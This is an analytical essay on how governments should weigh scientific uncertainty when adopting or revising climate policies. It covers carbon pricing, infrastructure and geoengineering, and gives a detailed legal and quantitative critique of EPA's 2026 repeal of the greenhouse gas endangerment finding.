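How long a government should wait for evidence before adopting a measure depends on how hard it is to undo both the measure and the harm of going without it.

Governments can start efficiency and research programs at once. They can end a research grant or an insulation subsidy in a few years, and will have lost little if the climate proves insensitive. David Robalino and Lempert found that a robust strategy includes technology incentives alongside a carbon tax if people even moderately expect that wider use will lower costs and that buyers differ in what they want.

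**A carbon price** is almost as easy to change, and a law can specify in advance what will trigger the change. Switzerland's levy on heating fuels rose automatically if the country missed emission targets the government had set for particular years. The levy began at 12 francs a tonne in 2008. In 2020, emissions from these fuels were 31% below their 1990 level, short of the 33% target, so the levy rose to 120 francs in 2022. The increase didn't require agreement on climate sensitivity. But 120 francs was the legal maximum, and in 2021 voters rejected a law that would have allowed a higher levy.

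Long-lived infrastructure needs more care. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) gives typical lifetimes of 20 to 70 years for energy production, 30 to 150 for buildings, and 30 to 200 for ports, bridges and reservoirs. Street plans last longer than a century. Waiting for evidence doesn't keep these choices open if builders carry on in the meantime. A government can often build in flexibility cheaply at the start, for instance by giving a sea wall foundations wide enough for a higher one. Kalra and colleagues warn that a dike can also attract people to the land behind it, putting more people in danger if the sea rises further than expected and nobody can raise the dike.

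**Carbon removal** covers measures with different risks. A forest costs little to plant, but a fire can return its carbon to the air. Carbon-capture machines are expensive, and that money is wasted if they prove unnecessary. It makes sense to fund a range of trial projects now and expand those that store carbon reliably below a set cost. Each project has to be measured directly, because its effect would be too small to detect against the natural variation in the land's carbon uptake. Li, Sippel and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining the time of emergence of anthropogenic signal*, found that even the whole human effect on that uptake took 26 to 66 years to become detectable in four climate models, and 289 years in a fifth. Governments should also be careful about emitting more today in the expectation of removing it later, because the removal may not happen.

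Waiting for evidence makes most sense for **solar geoengineering**, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, because it can be hard to reverse safely. The particles fall out within a year or two once spraying stops, but the greenhouse gases remain, so most of the masked warming would return quickly. If the particles had masked 1 °C and it came back within a decade, the planet would warm nearly four times as fast as it does now. The danger is small after a few years of light spraying and grows with the amount of warming masked.

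The side effects would also be hard to monitor. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) tested whether a statistical model could tell different spraying strategies apart in climate simulations. Global temperature didn't distinguish them because every strategy adjusted the spraying each year to hold it at the same level. Global rainfall and sea ice seemed to separate the strategies between 2049 and 2059, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Models that combined many variables and regions did better. A government that monitored only global temperature could therefore miss changes in rainfall that depended on the strategy.

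Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden end to the spraying is less likely than it sounds, because other countries could restart it within months if one stopped. Without any research, the world would also have nothing ready if warming turned out to be catastrophic. Both points support studying the method and deciding who would control it, but not spraying on a large scale before anyone knows what it does to rainfall.

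### How revisable policies go wrong

The most obvious failure is that a government reaches a trigger and ignores it, and the sign of this is repeated "one-off" exceptions. Britain's fuel duty is a good example, although its trigger was only a scheduled date. Official budget forecasts assumed the duty would rise with inflation, but governments cancelled every planned rise for more than a decade after 2011.

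Starting small is easier to justify if the policy expands by default. In the worked example with a 40% chance of a high response, suppose the government learns after ten years whether the response is high, but might fail to act on it. If the policy stays small unless the government expands it, starting small beats full action only when the government is at least 90% likely to act. That threshold falls to 81% if the policy expands unless the government stops it, because inaction then leads to some needless spending in the low case, which costs less than leaving the policy small in the high case. This is still a demanding standard, and a parliament can always repeal the default.

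Interested parties can also take over the review. In 2012, the US Environmental Protection Agency set emission standards for cars up to 2025 and promised to check by April 2018 whether the standards for later years were still appropriate. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the agency concluded that they were. In April 2018, under President Trump's appointee Scott Pruitt, it concluded that they were too strict. Fuel prices and car sales had also changed somewhat between the two decisions.

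A policy review is suspect if its conclusion depends more on who won the election than on the evidence. Britain's review of its emissions limit for 2023–2027 went better. Ministers had insisted on holding the review in 2014, but the law allowed them to change the limit only if circumstances had changed significantly. The independent Climate Change Committee advised that circumstances had not, and the government kept the limit. Rules like this make it harder to weaken a policy for convenience, but also to correct an honest mistake.

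"Adaptive" can become a euphemism for delay. To test whether it has, one can ask which observation, by which date, would make the government cut emissions, and whether it has prepared the cuts. Schlesinger and Jiang's 1991 phased approach had a date, but nobody was obliged to act on it. A deadline after which a modest measure took effect without a new vote would have distinguished postponement from indefinite waiting much more clearly.

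Too much flexibility makes projects more expensive to finance, because investors demand a higher return when the rules might change. A wind farm that costs $100 million has to earn about $7.1 million a year for 25 years to repay its investors at 5% interest. At 8% it has to earn $9.4 million a year, about a third more. Spain made such a change in the early 2010s, when it cut the payments it had promised to existing solar farms, which led to years of litigation. Friedman's carbon tax, which changes every year, could also raise financing costs if investors couldn't predict its direction.

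Governments can limit this by keeping their promises to existing projects and changing the terms only for new ones. Britain's offshore wind contracts, for example, each originally fixed a price for 15 years, while the government could change the terms, or buy less, at the next auction. A carbon price can work similarly if the law sets a range for the next decade and allows reviews to move the price only within it. The government gives up some freedom to respond to new evidence, but it pays less for everything it asks companies to build.

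## Judging official claims that the science is too uncertain to act on

Governments that postpone or repeal a climate policy often say that the science is too uncertain to justify it. Whether that reason is good enough is partly a legal question, because treaties and statutes set a level of proof and courts have ruled on when an agency can cite uncertainty as a reason not to act.

### How much certainty the law requires

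At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed in Principle 15 of their declaration that where the environment faces serious or irreversible harm, gaps in the science "shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective ways of preventing it. Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, from the same year, has nearly the same wording, with "should" in place of "shall". It adds that climate policies should be cost-effective "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost".

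These texts don't require any particular policy, but under them a government can't refuse a measure merely because scientists are less than certain. It can refuse a measure that isn't cost-effective. "Cost-effective" normally means the cheapest way of reaching a given goal, and it leaves open how ambitious the goal should be. If one measure cuts carbon dioxide for $40 a tonne and another for $200, a government can put off the second until it has made full use of the first, but it can't cite uncertainty about the climate to put off both.

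The US Clean Air Act sets its own standard of proof, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act before anyone has proved harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the head of EPA must act on emissions if he judges that they add to pollution that can "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people's health or welfare. Congress chose this wording in 1977, a year after a federal appeals court had let EPA reduce the lead in petrol on suggestive rather than conclusive evidence.

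In 2003 EPA turned down a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that the gases were not "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act, and that regulating them would be unwise anyway, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that "some residual uncertainty" does not excuse the agency from deciding. The uncertainty must be "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment" about whether the gases contribute to global warming, and if it is, EPA must say so.

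This test doesn't require precise estimates. A range of 2 to 5 °C for climate sensitivity is wide, but greenhouse gases warm the planet at every value in it. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that EPA had already described the uncertainty at length, and he couldn't see what more the majority wanted. The majority did leave the line between profound and residual uncertainty rather vague.

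In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting states' duties, including the duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. That duty applies even to states outside the climate treaties, and a state fails to meet it if it disregards plausible signs of risk because the science is incomplete. The opinion isn't binding, and it doesn't set how much any country has to cut its emissions.

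### The 2009 finding and the attempt to reopen the science

After losing in the Supreme Court, EPA had to make a judgement, and in 2009 it issued an "endangerment finding". It found that six greenhouse gases, counting emissions from every country, endanger public health and welfare, and that American vehicles contribute to the problem because they emitted 4.3% of the world's annual total. EPA admitted that it would normally want a larger share before regulating a local pollutant, but reasoned that contributors to a global problem must "do their part" because otherwise each would wait for the rest. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and EPA's later greenhouse gas standards for vehicles all depended on it.

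In August 2025 EPA proposed to withdraw the finding and repeal the standards. *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (EPA, 2025) relied mainly on the legal argument that the Act did not authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. As an alternative, EPA argued that it had "unreasonably analyzed the scientific record" in 2009 and that later developments cast doubt on the result. For instance, it considered the earlier predictions too pessimistic.

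EPA's alternative, scientific argument relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers whom the Energy Department had recruited that spring. NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) names them as John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that climate models tend to exaggerate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend in the United States, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. Koonin had written in 2014 that uncertainty need not be an excuse for inaction, but EPA was now using his work to support having no greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

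More than 85 climate scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of citing research selectively. Zeke Hausfather complained that the group had used one chart from the supplement to his study of old climate models to cast doubt on those models. The study had found that most of them predicted warming well.

The group was right that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants, and its complaint about very high emission scenarios looks stronger now that modellers have dropped the highest one. But the 2009 finding didn't depend on that scenario. The projections that EPA cited at the time ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100, and the lower figure assumed low emissions.

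The National Academies published their own review in September 2025. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, they concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had strengthened since 2009. Researchers still disagree about how fast the planet will warm, as the two 2026 estimates of the transient response show. That disagreement matters much less under the Clean Air Act than it would for setting a carbon price, because the Act's test is only whether one can reasonably anticipate danger.

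In January 2026 a federal court also found that the Energy Department had broken the law in how it ran the group, violating the rules on open meetings, open records and balanced membership for advisory committees, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. This doesn't show that the group's science was wrong, but open meetings and balanced membership are how a government would normally catch mistakes before relying on a report.

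### What the final rule rests on

EPA repealed the finding and the standards in February 2026, but without the scientific argument. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three grounds, and the agency considers each of them sufficient alone:

1. The relevant part of the Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it gives EPA no authority over global climate change.
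2. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, and Congress never gave it.
3. Even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change the climate too little to matter.

EPA did not base its repeal of the 2009 finding on scientific uncertainty. It wrote that its head, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the finding, but he made no new finding to replace it. The agency did not rely on the Climate Working Group for any part of the rule, and it said its legal conclusion holds "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved". The repeal is therefore neither an official ruling that climate science is too uncertain nor an endorsement of the science, which EPA expressly declined to give.

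Environmental lawyers quoted by NationofChange, a strongly partisan outlet, think EPA lacked a clear scientific case and so had to rely on a weaker legal one. EPA says it does not need to settle scientific questions under a law that gives it no authority over them, and both explanations could be true.

The first two grounds deserve to be taken seriously. Congress wrote this part of the Act decades ago with domestic air pollution in mind. Between 2007 and 2009 it considered but didn't pass bills that would have given EPA explicit power over greenhouse gases. In 2014 and 2022 the Supreme Court blocked EPA's attempts to extend greenhouse gas rules to many factories and buildings and to push electricity generation away from fossil fuels. EPA reads Massachusetts as deciding only that greenhouse gases can be air pollutants, and as leaving open whether vehicle standards had to follow. Someone could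 accept every IPCC finding and still believe that elected representatives should make a decision this large.

Opponents answer that the Supreme Court has already ruled on whether the Act can cover these gases, and that Congress has had nearly twenty years to overturn the ruling. Climate measurements will not settle this dispute because it is about who gets to decide.

The change from scientific to legal grounds also makes the repeal harder to reverse. A future administration could have answered a scientific objection with better evidence. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that if the courts accept that EPA has no authority, later administrations won't be able to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. Congress would have to pass a new law first, however alarming the evidence became.

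The repeal could also lead to others. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it leaves in place the rules for power plants, aircraft engines, and methane from oil and gas, but that parts of its reasoning arguably apply to them too. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (September 2026) that EPA is now doing the same for power plants.

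### The lawsuits

Health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the rule, as did eighteen young people. A trade association for electric transport sued two days later, and a coalition of 24 states and some cities and counties joined in March. All the cases are before the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which hears challenges to national rules of this kind.

So far the two sides have mostly argued about procedure. In April, several challengers petitioned EPA to reconsider, saying it had done the technical analysis behind its third argument after public comments closed. They also asked the court to put off the main arguments until EPA replied, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In July they asked for a 30-day pause. They pointed out in their motion that EPA's proposal had based the futility argument on the Climate Working Group's draft, and that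 the final rule replaced that draft with new modelling (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls this complaint trivial. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), he suspects that the court's slow schedule will keep the case alive until a new president can change course in 2029.

On October 5, 2026, the court refused the pause, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It also refused the young people's request to suspend the rule during the case, and left the judges who will hear the main arguments to settle a dispute about which documents belong in the record. The repeal therefore stayed in force, and the court had not yet ruled on whether it was lawful.

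### Would regulating vehicles be futile?

EPA's third ground is the only one that depends on climate modelling. The agency took a medium scenario for world emissions, ran it through a simple climate model, and then removed all exhaust emissions of greenhouse gases from American road vehicles. EPA reports these central estimates:

| | 2027 to 2050 | 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Further warming, whole world's emissions | 0.53 °C | 1.28 °C |
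| Part due to American vehicles | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C |
| Further sea-level rise, whole world's emissions | 12.4 cm | 69.5 cm |
| Part due to American vehicles | 0.09 cm | 1.4 cm |

(One sentence in the rule mistakenly gives the figure for 2100 as 0.013 °C.) Real standards would achieve less, because they apply only to new vehicles and the fleet takes more than twenty years to turn over. EPA calculates that standards that halved emissions would avoid 0.019 °C by 2100, about 1.5% of the further warming. The agency rounds this to 1% and calls it trivial.

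The temperature estimate looks sound. At the IPCC's central figure for warming per tonne, 0.037 °C corresponds to about 82 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 1.1 billion tonnes a year until 2100, which is reasonable for American road traffic. EPA also says that outside commenters who ran their own models got similar results.

Nobody will ever see the effect of American vehicle standards in the global temperature record. EPA emphasizes this, noting that global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the standards' effect of 0.037 °C in 2100. But that comparison only addresses whether the effect can be detected. If an extra degree of warming costs 0.9% of world output a year, as the Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2014 for the step from 2 to 3 °C, then 0.037 °C costs about 0.03%. At today's output that is more than $30 billion a year, though nobody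 could detect it in the economic statistics either.

Whether the standards are worth having depends on what each avoided tonne costs. Halving vehicle emissions would avoid about 41 billion tonnes by 2100. That would cost about $50 a tonne if the total were $2 trillion, and nearly $150 if it were $6 trillion. In the earlier illustration, avoiding a tonne was worth between $60 and $140 across the IPCC's likely range, so the lower cost would be worth paying throughout that range and the higher one would be too much throughout it. EPA speaks of "trillions of dollars in costs", but it also says that it did not rely on its own cost-benefit analysis and that the US government no longer uses the social cost of carbon to estimate costs and benefits. It is comparing a large sum of money with a small fraction of a degree without the usual method of putting a dollar value on avoided warming.

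The argument also fails if everyone uses it. About 35 sources the size of American road traffic would account for all the further warming in EPA's scenario (1.28 °C divided by 0.037 °C). Regulators could truthfully call each source's contribution too small to measure, and the planet would still warm by 1.28 °C. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* observes that the logic applies at least as strongly to American power plants, which emit less than vehicles do. One can also make any source negligible by dividing it up, for instance into cars and lorries or into the cars of each state, but this doesn't change the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions.

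American emissions cuts limit warming even if other countries do not follow. The claim that they are pointless unless others follow is a more persuasive version of the official argument against acting. EPA attributes most of the rise in greenhouse gases to foreign emissions, and contrasts the problem with smog, where a vehicle standard improves Americans' health whatever other countries do. But warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, so avoiding a tonne prevents about the same amount of warming whether or not anyone else cuts. If damage grows faster than warming, avoiding that tonne prevents more damage when other countries do nothing. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 2007, when it noted that lower American emissions would slow the global increase regardless of what happened elsewhere.

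Most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. A government that counted only harm to its own residents would put a much lower value on each tonne, and might reasonably reject measures that would pass if it counted harm worldwide. That is a choice about whose losses count, and if every country makes it, most end up worse off than if all had agreed to cut emissions. EPA called this a "tragedy of the commons" in 2009. The International Court of Justice considered the same problem and concluded that a state can be responsible for its own contribution even when many others have contributed.

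The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that EPA has presented futility, a scientific claim, as a reading of the statute. The group is suing EPA, but the objection is partly right. EPA says it accepts the climate models only for the sake of argument, to show that these standards do little even if the critics are right about the climate. That is a legitimate way to argue, but anyone who accepts the model for that purpose has to accept its other results too, including projected warming in 2100 of 2.66 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.87 °C. EPA can't consistently use the model to show that vehicles matter little and then call the science too unsettled to show that warming is a danger.

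EPA's best point is that it had never properly asked what the standards would achieve. In 2009 it said that projecting the effects of future rules would be unworkable. When it wrote those rules, by its own account, it estimated the tonnes of emissions they would save but never returned to the effect on health and welfare. People who have to pay more for a car or a lorry are entitled to an estimate of what they are getting. Such an estimate might show that the money would do more good elsewhere, or that a carbon tax would cut the same emissions more cheaply. Principle 15 allows that kind of argument about cost-effectiveness, and EPA could have made it with the analysis it set aside.

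### Questions to ask about any such claim

- Which quantity is uncertain: the human share of past warming, the warming per tonne, or the effect and cost of a policy?
- Does its range include values at which a different policy would be better?
- What evidence would end the wait? An official who can't name any is probably objecting to something other than the uncertainty. Under EPA's final rule, no discovery about the climate would bring the vehicle standards back.
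- By when could that evidence arrive, and what will the government do if it doesn't?
- What happens in the meantime? Many of the cars that Americans buy next year will still be on the road in the 2040s. A fact sheet from EPA (2026) adds that manufacturers no longer have to measure or report greenhouse gas emissions under the repealed programme, although the agency has kept the fuel-economy tests, from which one can still work out most of the carbon dioxide.
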